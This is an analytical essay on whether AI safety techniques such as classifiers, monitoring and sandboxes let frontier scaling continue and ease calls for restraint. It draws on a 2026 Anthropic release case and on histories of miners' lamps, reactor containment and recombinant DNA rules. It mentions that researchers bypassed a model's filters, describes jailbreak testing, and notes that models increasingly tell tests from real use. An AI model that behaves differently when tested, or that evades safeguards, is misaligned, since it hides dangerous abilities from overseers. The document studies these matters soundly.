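# Whether safety and containment techniques let frontier AI scaling continue and weaken pressure to limit it

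## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers manage the risk with safety techniques, which are technical measures such as filters, monitoring and isolated test environments. In April 2026, the developer Anthropic decided against a general release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model's capabilities had jumped so far. Anthropic then built filters that intercept dangerous requests, and on June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

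Two claims about safety techniques are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other. The scaling claim is that safety techniques allow AI scaling to continue when it would otherwise slow or stop. The pressure claim is that they weaken the demand for restraint. Restraint here means any decision, voluntary or legal, to slow, pause, cap or forgo development or deployment.

| | Pressure claim true | Pressure claim false |
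|---|---|---|
| **Scaling claim true** | A safeguard frees a model that the company was holding back, and calls for limits fade. | A safeguard frees the model, but calls for limits stay as strong as before or grow. |
| **Scaling claim false** | Chips or money set the pace, so the safeguard frees nothing, but it reassures people who wanted limits. | Chips or money set the pace and nobody's view of limits changes. The safeguard only alters how risky the model is. |

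A safety technique can help a company release a model without reducing pressure to limit scaling. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 three days after its release, and that the company suspended access for all users. Safety work may also weaken that pressure without affecting how fast a company scales. For example, a company short of chips may already be building as fast as its supply allows, while its safety announcements persuade legislators that a bill can wait.

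### Scaling, safety techniques and restraint

Scaling means building more capable models by using more computing power, data and research effort, and deploying them more widely. Developers expect larger inputs to produce more capable models because of scaling laws, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as systematic relationships between a model's performance and inputs such as its size, data and computing power. The inputs are growing fast. *AI scaling*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

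The definition covers both building and deploying models, and a safety technique may affect only one of these. Anthropic had already trained Mythos Preview when it decided to withhold the model, and two months later it had a successor that it described as comparable or somewhat stronger. So the missing safeguard delayed general release, but there is no sign that it delayed development. A delayed release could still slow development indirectly, since sales help pay for the next model.

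Safety techniques fall into four main kinds. Alignment training trains a model to use its abilities as people intend, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers the model towards answers that people rate highly. Misuse safeguards stop people from getting harmful help from a model. In Fable 5, for example, separate AI systems called classifiers pick out requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Monitoring checks for signs of trouble while a model is in use, for example in users' requests or in the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Containment puts physical or digital barriers between a hazard and the outside world. For AI, this often means a sandbox, a closed environment where a model can run programs but cannot, for example, reach the internet.

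None of these techniques is dependable alone. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before but still at a relatively high rate, and that developers may need to combine several layers of safeguards. Containment also directly reduces a model's usefulness, because much of the work customers want from it requires interacting with the outside world.

Restraint is the alternative to safety techniques, but in practice each depends on the other. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes if-then commitments, under which a developer whose model reaches a stated capability must have stated protections in place and, if necessary, delay development or deployment until they are ready. Such a commitment restrains a company only until it has the protections. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, gives a reason why safety techniques also depend on restraint.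 It describes a safety range, which technical safety research extends, and a capability frontier, which AI research in general pushes outward. When the frontier is about to leave the safety range, somebody has to be able to stop development. Without that ability, there is little point in a test that shows a model to be unsafe. If the pressure claim is true, safety techniques could weaken the ability to stop, which many of them need in order to be useful.

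### The binding-constraint test

Economists call the factor that actually limits an activity its binding constraint. Relaxing it lets the activity grow, and relaxing something else does not. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, turned the idea into a decision tree for working out what holds back a country's economy. Applied to AI, it gives a test of the scaling claim. In its simplest form:

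scaling = the smallest of M, K, D and R

Here M is the amount of scaling that the available money would pay for, K is the amount that the supply of chips and electricity allows, and D is the amount that customers want. R is the amount whose risk the developer or its government will accept, and a safety technique raises it.

In an invented example, M is 10, K is 6, D is 8 and R is 4, so risk holds scaling at 4. A new technique raises R to 9. Scaling then rises to 6, where the chip shortage stops it, and the rest of the improvement widens the safety margin. If R had started at 7, the same technique would have left scaling at 6, and the whole improvement would have widened the safety margin. The scaling claim is true in the first case and false in the second, although the technique is the same.

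Most forecasts of AI growth concentrate on M and K. In a forecast to 2030, Epoch AI expected electrical power to limit growth first and chip-making capacity second. It estimates that a developer can rent a small number of chips immediately, but needs one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre and two to three for one costing $10 billion to $30 billion. In 2026 the leading companies could still outgrow the industry as a whole because their revenue and funding let them take a rising share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects total chip production to limit them more directly within a few years. These analyses assess technical and economic feasibility, so their omission of risk does not prove that risk never limits growth. Given that omission, though, anyone who holds the scaling claim has to show, case by case, that risk was the limit.

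The Mythos case passes part of the test. Anthropic named risk as its reason for limiting use before the safeguard existed. In the April announcement that Willison quotes, it tied wider use to progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. There was clearly demand. Once the filters were in place, computing capacity immediately became the limit, which is consistent with the formula. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it as a standard feature when it had enough capacity.

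Other things changed in the same two months, however. The June models cost customers less than half as much as Mythos Preview, so price may also have prevented a mass release in April. Just over a week before the launch, the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing (Goldman, 2026), which gave it a commercial reason to have its best model on sale. It also expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and nobody knows how long it would have delayed a general release once they did. The filters probably brought that release forward, but it is unknown by how much.

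According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which only vetted researchers and partners get unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills.

The four limits in the formula can affect one another, although the formula treats them as independent. Frightened investors lower M, and a technique that makes a model more reliable may raise D by making the model more useful to customers. A safety technique can therefore speed up scaling by improving the product, even when nobody was holding back out of fear. Evidence for this effect has to come from sales rather than from decisions about risk.

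### Where pressure comes from

The pressure claim needs its own evidence, and "pressure" is too vague to test until it is tied to things that people do. Six groups can press a developer or a government for restraint:

- Staff can refuse work, resign or object in public. Weaker pressure would mean fewer resignations and open letters that give safety as the reason.
- Customers can put off a purchase or insist on outside testing. Weaker pressure would show in contracts that drop such conditions.
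- Investors can attach conditions to their money or demand a higher return for the risk. If a safeguard eased their worry, capital would become cheaper after the company announced it.
- Insurers can exclude AI harms from a policy or charge more to cover them. Bengio and colleagues list insurance markets and legal liability among the incentives that shape how much companies invest in protection. Lower premiums and fewer exclusions would be the sign here.
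- The public can support limits in polls, at elections and in protests. The telling comparison is between people who have heard about a safeguard and similar people who have not.
- Legislators and governments can pass laws or issue orders. Weaker pressure would mean bills that stall, bills that swap a cap on development for a duty to install safeguards, or orders that officials withdraw.

The export controls on Fable 5 are an example of that last sign. The government imposed them after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's filters. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. A legal restriction ended after a technical fix, as the pressure claim predicts. But Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff for joint work and computing power for official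 testing, so the classifier may not be the only reason the controls ended.

"Weaker" must mean weaker than it would have been without the technique. Calls for limits may rise for years because of job losses or a frightening incident, even if safety techniques keep them lower than they would otherwise be. Public concern may also fall after a company announces a safeguard, but for unrelated reasons. A rising or falling trend is therefore weak evidence without a comparison group.

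### Real safety, perceived safety and risk compensation

Real safety is how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Perceived safety is what decision-makers believe about these risks. Companies release models and governments relax rules based on perceived safety, but the accidents that follow depend on real safety.

A developer's judgement of its safeguards can change quickly. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that the company and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" the safeguards that a general release would require. A week later the company judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, so it may have completed the safeguards that week, but an outsider cannot tell whether it did or whether it changed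 the standard it applied. Tests gave some support to the company's judgement. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

Perceived safety then collapsed, although by Anthropic's account real safety had barely changed, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but US government testers who examined both the old and new safeguards agreed that they were very strong. Access went from worldwide to none and back within three weeks, mostly because of what officials believed about the filters.

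Errors in the other direction are more worrying, because trust in an ineffective technique could lead to more scaling and less pressure to limit it, without providing any protection. People can misplace their trust by mistaking better performance for better safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters in other industries, gives the example of software that recognises objects in images. Greater accuracy reduces its mistakes but also makes it a more powerful tool for surveillance. Testing can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release.

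Protection that works can still fail to reduce harm if people respond to it by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation. Suppose a driver fits winter tyres that halve the chance of a skid at any given speed, and then drives faster on icy roads. If the chance of a skid ends up at three quarters of its old level, the driver has offset half of the benefit. If it returns to its old level, the driver has offset all of it, and if the driver goes faster still, skids become more common than they were before the new tyres. The mathematical conditions for each outcome are covered later, with the formal models of AI developers.

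The scaling claim is about the pace of scaling, not the level of danger. It can be true while the danger falls, provided that the extra scaling uses up only part of the added protection. Some regulatory proposals would write this exchange of added safety for faster scaling into law. The AI Futures Project, a group that proposes limits on frontier AI, suggests capping the existential risk that each company may incur at, for example, 1 percent a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that such a cap fixes the risk and lets the length of the delay vary. When the cap is what limits a company's pace, better safety research speeds up development without lowering the monthly risk. The size of the speedup depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

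### What other industries can show

AI has a short record. Companies have publicly withheld few models, and the pauses of late 2026 are too recent to show lasting effects. Mines, nuclear reactors, gene research, oil drilling and road traffic offer decades of evidence, and in some of these fields researchers can count accidents before and after a new protection was introduced.

Such evidence can show whether a protective device has ever let people do work previously judged too dangerous, whether an agreement on containment has ever ended a ban, and whether users take more risk when they feel protected. A clear example of any of these mechanisms refutes the argument that it could not happen with AI.

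Historical cases cannot show how large the effect is for AI. Drivers' response to seat belts is no guide to how many more chips a company buys when a filter passes its tests. The hazard also differs, because people deliberately attack AI safeguards and the models behind them grow more capable every few months, whereas firedamp, the explosive gas in coal mines, did not adapt to the miner's lamp. AI developers also choose the technique, run many of the tests and decide on the release, so perceived safety matters more than it does where an independent inspector makes the final decision. People also tend to remember the dramatic historical cases, so a collection of them will overstate how often protection led to expansion or disaster.

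## Miners' lamps and reactor containment, 1815 to 1979

Coal miners in the early nineteenth century worked by candlelight, and in a gassy pit a candle could set off an explosion. History Today's *Davy's lamp described* recounts one at Felling Colliery, near Gateshead, that killed 92 men and boys in May 1812. The Pitt Rivers Museum cites a count of 558 deaths in Northumberland and Durham between 1786 and 1815, from major incidents alone. The only substitute for a naked flame was a device called a steel mill, which gave very little light, needed two people working in turns and could still ignite some mixtures of gas.

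In late 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy enclosed a lamp's flame in a cylinder of fine wire gauze. Firedamp drifts in through the mesh and burns there, but the metal draws off enough heat to keep the gas outside from catching fire. Gresham College's *Safety Underground* quotes Davy writing that December that he could confine the flame "like a bird in a cage". A test at Hebburn colliery in January 1816 succeeded. The flame also changes colour and shape with the amount of gas in the air, so the lamp can be used to detect gas. Pit deputies still carry one for that reason, according to History Today's *Humphry Davy and the Murder Lamp*.

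Thirteen years after that test, a House of Lords committee asked J. Buddle, an expert on the collieries of the Tyne and Wear, whether the lamp had reduced explosions. In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* (1829), he said he thought it had. But average loss of life over the past 34 years had been "nearly about the same", although miners had had the lamp for scarcely half of that time. He explained that owners were now working far more dangerous mines, which they "could not have possibly worked without" the lamp. Owners had also reopened old collieries that produced the best coal. *A Few Words on the Nature and Utility* of the lamp (1842), a booklet for colliers printed by the Royal Commission on Children in the Mines, agrees that firedamp had been an "almost insurmountable obstacle" to working many pits.

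Buddle was a well-placed witness, and his statement that particular mines were closed because of a hazard and opened because of a device is good evidence for part of the scaling claim. It does not show that each miner was in as much danger as before. Buddle put the workforce on the two rivers at about 21,000. If it had been 14,000 before the lamp (an invented figure), an unchanged number of deaths would mean that the risk to each worker had fallen by a third. His statement also does not show that the lamp raised total output by much. Buddle told the committee that colliers could earn five shillings a day "if they had work to enable them to do so". Demand for coal may therefore have been what limited output by 1829, and the lamp may have changed which seams owners worked more than how much coal they sold.

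The deaths have other possible causes. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions* reports that the gauze in some lamps became red hot, making an explosion inevitable. In 1866, about 1,000 miners a year were dying in British collieries, and journalists from The Engineer blamed many of these deaths indirectly on the lamp's poor light (*May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety*). According to the Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp*, a Royal Commission of 1879–86 stressed that the older lamps were insecure, although many mines still used them. Some miners therefore died because the lamps protected them less than they believed, and others because having the lamps led them to work in more dangerous places. Buddle's totals cannot be used to separate these two causes. Statistical studies that try to, mostly of drivers, came much later.

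The lamp did not end demands for regulation either. Parliament held another inquiry into mine accidents in 1835 and passed an inspection law in 1850, though it might have acted sooner without the lamp.

### From distance to containment

Nuclear power is a better test because a regulator had to decide where each reactor could go and recorded its reasons. In the United States, that regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which from 1954 was legally required both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) gives the most detailed account of its decisions. Walker was the historian of the agency that succeeded the AEC as regulator, but he writes that the agency left him free to reach his own conclusions.

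At first the AEC relied on distance, and in the late 1940s and early 1950s it put its earliest reactors far from towns. A rule of thumb that later writers date to 1950 set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, at 0.01 times the square root of its thermal power in kilowatts. For a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts (3 million kilowatts) of heat, the radius would be about 17 miles and the zone would cover more than 900 square miles, which is more land than any utility could buy near a large city.

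Utilities wanted to build near cities because moving electricity is expensive. Consolidated Edison, which supplied New York, put the cost of transmission lines in urban areas at $3 million a mile, since many had to go underground. Designers therefore began to rely on barriers instead of distance. General Electric enclosed a reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from the Albany area, in a large steel shell. A research reactor near Chicago went into a gas-tight concrete building. Nearly every nuclear plant that Americans built after 1957 had a containment structure, and the few exceptions were mostly experimental reactors at remote sites. Inside these structures, engineers added "engineered safeguards" such as sprays to cool the core, pools to absorb steam pressure and filters to trap radioactive particles.

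Nobody could work out how many miles a given safeguard was worth. When the AEC's regulatory staff drafted siting rules in 1959, they gave most weight to distance. Industry objected, and so did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviewed every application. The criteria that took effect in 1962 were looser. They defined three distances:

- The exclusion area is land that the plant's owner controls. A person standing at its edge for two hours after a major accident must not receive more than a set dose of radiation.
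- The low population zone has few enough residents for the authorities to protect or evacuate them. A person at its outer edge must stay below the same limit for the whole time that the radioactive cloud takes to pass.
- The population centre distance runs from the reactor to the nearest built-up area with more than about 25,000 residents.

The AEC published a sample calculation separately, so that it would not bind anyone, and encouraged applicants to show that other features of a plant could make up for a shorter distance.

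Consolidated Edison tested this offer before the criteria had taken effect. In December 1962 it applied to build the world's largest power reactor at Ravenswood, in Queens, about a mile and a half from Central Park. For a reactor of that power, the sample calculation gave an exclusion distance of one mile, a low population zone of 16.5 miles and a population centre distance of 21.5 miles. Ravenswood's exclusion area would have measured 675 by 550 feet, and five million people lived or worked within five miles. To compensate for the missing distance, the company proposed a concrete dome seven feet thick with two steel shells inside it. Pumps would keep the space between the shells below atmospheric pressure and send any leak back inside.

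The AEC's staff were not persuaded. A computer study found that people nearby could receive more than the permitted dose even if every safeguard worked as planned. The company withdrew in January 1964, officially because it could buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada. Walker describes four other applications from the same decade that show where the limit settled.

| Proposed plant | Surroundings | Outcome |
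|---|---|---|
| Edgar, Massachusetts | 9 miles from central Boston, with 250,000 people within 5 miles | Staff warned that they would not approve it, and the company moved to a site near Plymouth. |
| Indian Point II, New York | 24 miles from New York City, with about 155,000 people within 10 miles | The AEC approved it with extra cooling systems. |
| Burlington, New Jersey | 11 miles from Trenton and 17 from Philadelphia | The advisory committee found the site unsuitable, and the company moved to a sparsely populated township. |
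| Zion, Illinois (two reactors) | Between Chicago and Milwaukee, with about 200,000 people within 10 miles | The AEC approved it, and staff required additional filters. |

Containment and engineered safeguards allowed large reactors to be licensed at sites that a rule based on distance alone would have excluded, but none was built in the middle of a city. The population densities around Indian Point and Zion became the unofficial upper limit for new sites.

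Safeguards also affected the debate over whether to ban reactors from large cities. In 1965 the regulatory staff asked the AEC's commissioners for such a ban, and estimated that it would take about ten years to gain enough experience with the new safeguards. The commissioners refused, largely because they feared that a ban would discourage the growth of nuclear power. The advisory committee also opposed a ban, arguing that companies should be free to propose better protection. Among officials, the prospect of future safeguards therefore helped defeat a formal limit, as the pressure claim predicts, but the staff still kept an informal one.

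### What drove the reactor boom

American utilities bought few reactors during the first years of containment. By 1962 the United States had 14 in operation or under construction, and none could compete with fossil fuel on price. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), also by the regulator's historians, reports that utilities later bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968. Nuclear plants made up 49 percent of the generating capacity that American utilities ordered in 1967.

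Containment had been standard since 1957, so it cannot explain a boom that began in 1966. Walker and Wellock give commercial reasons for the boom. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it. Westinghouse followed with similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts. Utilities had also begun to share power, which made very large plants less risky, and public concern about air pollution was making coal less attractive.

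Liability was another obstacle, one that engineers could not remove. A government study in 1957 estimated that an accident in which both emergency cooling and containment failed could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Private insurers would cover $60 million per reactor. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant already under construction unless the government provided more cover. In August 1957 Congress agreed to add $500 million. The combined cover was about 8 percent of the worst-case damage, but it was enough for the companies to proceed. The law moved the cost of an accident onto taxpayers and victims, and it explains part of the continued construction that the scaling claim would attribute to safety techniques.

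Cost was the binding constraint on reactor building until about 1963. Once prices fell, the level of risk the AEC would accept began to matter, because it determined how large a plant could be and how close to its customers. If the AEC had still required 17 empty miles around a plant, many of the orders of 1966 and 1967 would have had no site. Cheap contracts started the boom, but it also depended on containment.

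Reactors grew in size faster than engineers gained experience running them. When Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, engineers had run only plants of about 200 electrical megawatts or less. By then the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 reactors larger than Oyster Creek's 515 megawatts, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

### Larger reactors and the melted core

The growth in reactor size undermined the containment that had helped to permit it. After control rods stop the chain reaction, radioactive material in the core keeps giving off heat, at first about 7 percent of the previous level, or about 210 megawatts in a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat can melt the core unless an emergency system replaces the water.

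Experts were confident that the containment buildings of the older, smaller reactors would hold even if the core melted through its steel vessel. In 1966 the advisory committee was no longer confident of this for the new, larger designs. A larger core gives off more heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn down through the concrete floor, which engineers called the China syndrome. It might also hit water and cause a steam explosion, or release gases that would explode.

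Reactor safety depended on layers of protection, which engineers call defence in depth. E&E News' *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate* describes this as working out how a reactor crisis could happen and then adding redundant protection against it. The layers' failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a core melts once in 10,000 years of operation and that the containment fails for unrelated reasons one time in 100. A large release then happens once in a million years. But if the melted core breaks the containment, the containment adds no protection, and a large release happens once in 10,000 years.

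The advisory committee drafted a letter urging the AEC to develop reactors that could withstand a melted core, and to make emergency cooling more reliable. The commissioners asked it not to send the letter. They worried that the public would misunderstand it, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, feared it would harm the industry. Instead the AEC set up a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert, with six members from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutes. In its report of October 1967, the task force expressed confidence in existing cooling systems but conceded that if those systems failed, knowledge was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that the containment would survive. The AEC published the report with a press release that gave no hint of this uncertainty.

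Safety now depended mainly on emergency cooling to prevent a core from melting. James Young, a General Electric executive, suggested to Seaborg that better cooling might allow "compensating adjustments" in the equipment that limits the consequences of an accident. Plants would give up some of that protection in return for better prevention. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, advised against this because plants would need both prevention and protection until a major accident was so unlikely that regulators could ignore it.

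Nobody had tested emergency cooling at anything like full size. The AEC had hoped to have a test reactor ready by 1965, but it was still under construction in 1969, partly because the AEC had moved money to a more advanced type of reactor. Meanwhile, the agency kept issuing construction permits to plants with improved cooling systems. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break that had let out the original coolant. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that the systems would fail, but it did show that the calculations behind them could be badly wrong.

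Walker and Wellock report that the AEC tried to keep the tests out of public view and withheld information about them even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, which would force some plants to run at lower power. News of the tests came out anyway, and critics called for a halt to licensing and the shutdown of the 11 plants then operating. The AEC's public hearings began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim rules. The hearings also exposed disagreement among the agency's experts, which made the front pages of newspapers.

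The reactor programme continued throughout this dispute, and opposition kept growing. The AEC had allowed expansion because it trusted a barrier. When it learned that the barrier might not hold, it relied on a second system that it had not yet tested, and it kept issuing permits while it investigated. A safety technique can therefore sustain scaling for years on weak evidence, as long as the people who grant permission believe in it.

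### Protection and protest

Containment did not reassure the people who would live near the proposed Ravenswood nuclear plant in Queens. In February 1963, some 250 to 300 residents came to a church hall to hear about the project. Company engineers explained the safety devices, but the audience applauded the speakers who opposed the plant. David Lilienthal, a former AEC chairman, told Congress that he "would not dream of living" in Queens if the company built there. The New York City Council held hearings on a bill to ban industrial reactors from the city.

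Without its double containment, Ravenswood could hardly have been a serious proposal, and those residents would have had nothing to protest about. A safety technique can thus increase pressure for restraint by letting developers bring a hazard closer to more people. But fallout from nuclear weapons tests had already made the public anxious about radiation, so the plant's location does not explain all of the opposition.

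Technical remedies had mixed effects on public pressure against nuclear power in two disputes of the late 1960s and early 1970s. In the first, environmentalists objected that power plants were discharging hot water into rivers and harming fish. Utilities resisted at first, then added cooling towers and ponds, and the controversy died out. The second dispute was over the small amounts of radiation that plants release in normal operation. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the permitted amount in liquids and less than 1 percent in gases. Two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory nevertheless argued in 1969 that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, it would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year. Most radiation specialists thought the risk was far smaller. In 1971 the AEC proposed cutting the permitted levels by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure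 the public. Many critics were unmoved because they doubted that the agency would enforce the change.

Anyone can see a cooling tower or measure a river's temperature, but a radiation limit reassures people only if they trust the agency that sets it. By 1971 many did not trust the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress split the agency in 1974, and a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975.

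### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the core. Emergency cooling started as designed. The operators, who could not tell from their instruments that the reactor was losing water, turned the flow down to a trickle. About half the core melted before anyone understood what was happening.

The containment at Three Mile Island was not breached. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 escaped. Later studies found no increase in cancer over two decades that researchers could attribute to the accident. Seven years after the accident, a reactor with no containment building exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Walker and Wellock report that iodine-131 levels around Three Mile Island were three times as high after that explosion as they had been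 after the local accident. Three Mile Island did not settle the question that the advisory committee raised in 1966, though, because operators restored cooling water before the whole core melted.

Public opinion moved the other way. About 144,000 people left the area over five days, while officials gave conflicting accounts of whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. In one survey, opponents of building more nuclear plants outnumbered supporters for the first time, although polls also found that most people did not want to close the existing ones. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident and may have caused some of the alarm. Still, Walker and Wellock suggest a simpler reason, that the industry and its regulators had treated so severe an accident as almost impossible, and then it happened. People gave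 more weight to the failure of every earlier safeguard than to how well the last barrier worked.

A barrier can therefore work while pressure for restraint rises, which refutes the strong claim that working protection always calms people. The weaker claim that protection limits this pressure still holds, because a breach would surely have produced a far greater reaction, and containment may have prevented demands to shut down the whole industry.

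Three Mile Island's effect on reactor building is harder to judge. The NRC stopped granting operating licences after the accident, ended the pause for fuel loading and low-power testing in February 1980, and issued its first full-power licence that August. In the following nine years it licensed more than 40 other reactors, most of which had received construction permits in the mid-1970s. So the accident delayed plants that were already under construction, but most of those that applied for a licence went on to operate. Utilities placed their last order for a new reactor in 1978, the year before the accident, and had placed no more by 1986. The accident therefore cannot have started the halt in orders, though it may have helped to prolong it. Evidence that a containment building could survive a partial meltdown did not bring orders back. Utilities could still get licences for the plants they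 had started, so a stronger building would not have removed whatever kept them from ordering more, whether cost, demand for electricity or fear of local opposition.

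## Research and drilling bans lifted after containment was agreed, 1974 to 2025

Reactor containment influenced where American utilities could build, but there was no reactor ban for it to end. Cases where an activity had already been stopped are a more direct test of the claim that containment lets AI scaling continue. Biologists stopped some gene experiments in 1974, and the US government stopped deepwater oil drilling in 2010. Both resumed within a year under containment rules. The government also stopped funding experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, in 2014 and again in 2025, but high-containment laboratories did not settle the dispute over this research.

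### The recombinant DNA moratorium

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy the resulting "recombinant DNA" inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. A National Academy of Sciences committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, worried that altered bacteria might escape and pass on their new genes. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on July 26, 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

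The committee asked scientists to wait until the hazards were better evaluated "or until adequate methods are developed" to stop the molecules spreading. The request therefore worked like an if-then commitment, with containment as one of two conditions for ending the pause from the start. The committee also wanted an international meeting early the next year, so it expected to reconsider soon. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

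The roughly 150 scientists who met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 knew little more about the hazards than they had in July 1974. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) gave the participants' ignorance as the reason for caution. They nevertheless agreed that most of the work should proceed, relying on adequate barriers because the hazards were still poorly understood.

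The participants' main principle was to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. They described four levels of physical containment. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. Those at the highest level entered through air locks, showered on the way out and worked in cabinets with filtered or incinerated exhaust air. The participants emphasized biological barriers even more, meaning bacteria and DNA carriers that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. They expected these barriers to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude", but most of them did not exist yet.

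The ban had shrunk to a few experiments for which no available containment was good enough: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make harmful products. We would expect this narrowing if the scaling claim is true.

For some other work, though, the new rules were stricter than the moratorium. The 1974 letter had only asked scientists to carefully weigh any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria. After Asilomar, scientists who did this with DNA from mammals or birds needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host. The moratorium was also voluntary and might have collapsed if it had gone on for years, so agreed containment may have held back some research that a collapse would have allowed.

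### The 1976 guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned these principles into conditions for its grant holders on June 23, 1976. Its guidelines named the physical levels P1 to P4 and graded the biological barriers from EK1 to EK3:

- EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which already survives poorly in the gut.
- EK2 was a strain weakened so far that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going under conditions like those outside the laboratory.
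- EK3 was a strain that had also met this standard in tests on animals or people.

Researchers could use a stronger barrier of one kind to make up for a weaker barrier of the other. Primate DNA caused the most concern because it might contain viruses able to infect people. Experiments with it required either a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host.

A dense culture holds about a billion bacteria per millilitre. A one-millilitre spill of a strain exactly at the EK2 limit would release about 10 bacteria that could perpetuate the foreign DNA. A 10-litre spill would release about 100,000. The weakened strain made an accident far less dangerous, but the risk still grew with the volume spilled, which helps to explain why the participants at Asilomar had singled out large cultures.

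Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built a bacterial strain that could not make its cell wall without a nutrient that is scarce in the gut. Bile also killed it. NIH certified the strain as an EK2 host in 1976. Laboratories whose experiments required an EK2 host had the money and the method but could not start until one was certified, so better containment allowed that research to proceed.

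### Cambridge and the relaxation of the rules

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held a hearing on the plan the day NIH issued its guidelines, at the urging of Mayor Alfred Vellucci. Two weeks later it voted to halt all P3 and P4 work in the city for three months, and it later extended the halt. As with the proposed reactor in Queens, containment had made possible a specific local project that residents could oppose.

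The council appointed a review board of residents, most of them not scientists, which heard both sides for several months. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under stricter conditions than NIH's. P3 work would need at least an EK2 host, for example, and a city committee would oversee it. The council made these conditions law on February 7, 1977. Better containment helped end the local halt, but the board was also independent of Harvard and could set its own terms, so the case does not show whether the city would have accepted the same safeguards on Harvard's word alone.

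Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none. That June, infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not accidentally turn the E. coli strain K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. In experiments published in 1979, government scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Some preparations infected mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself.

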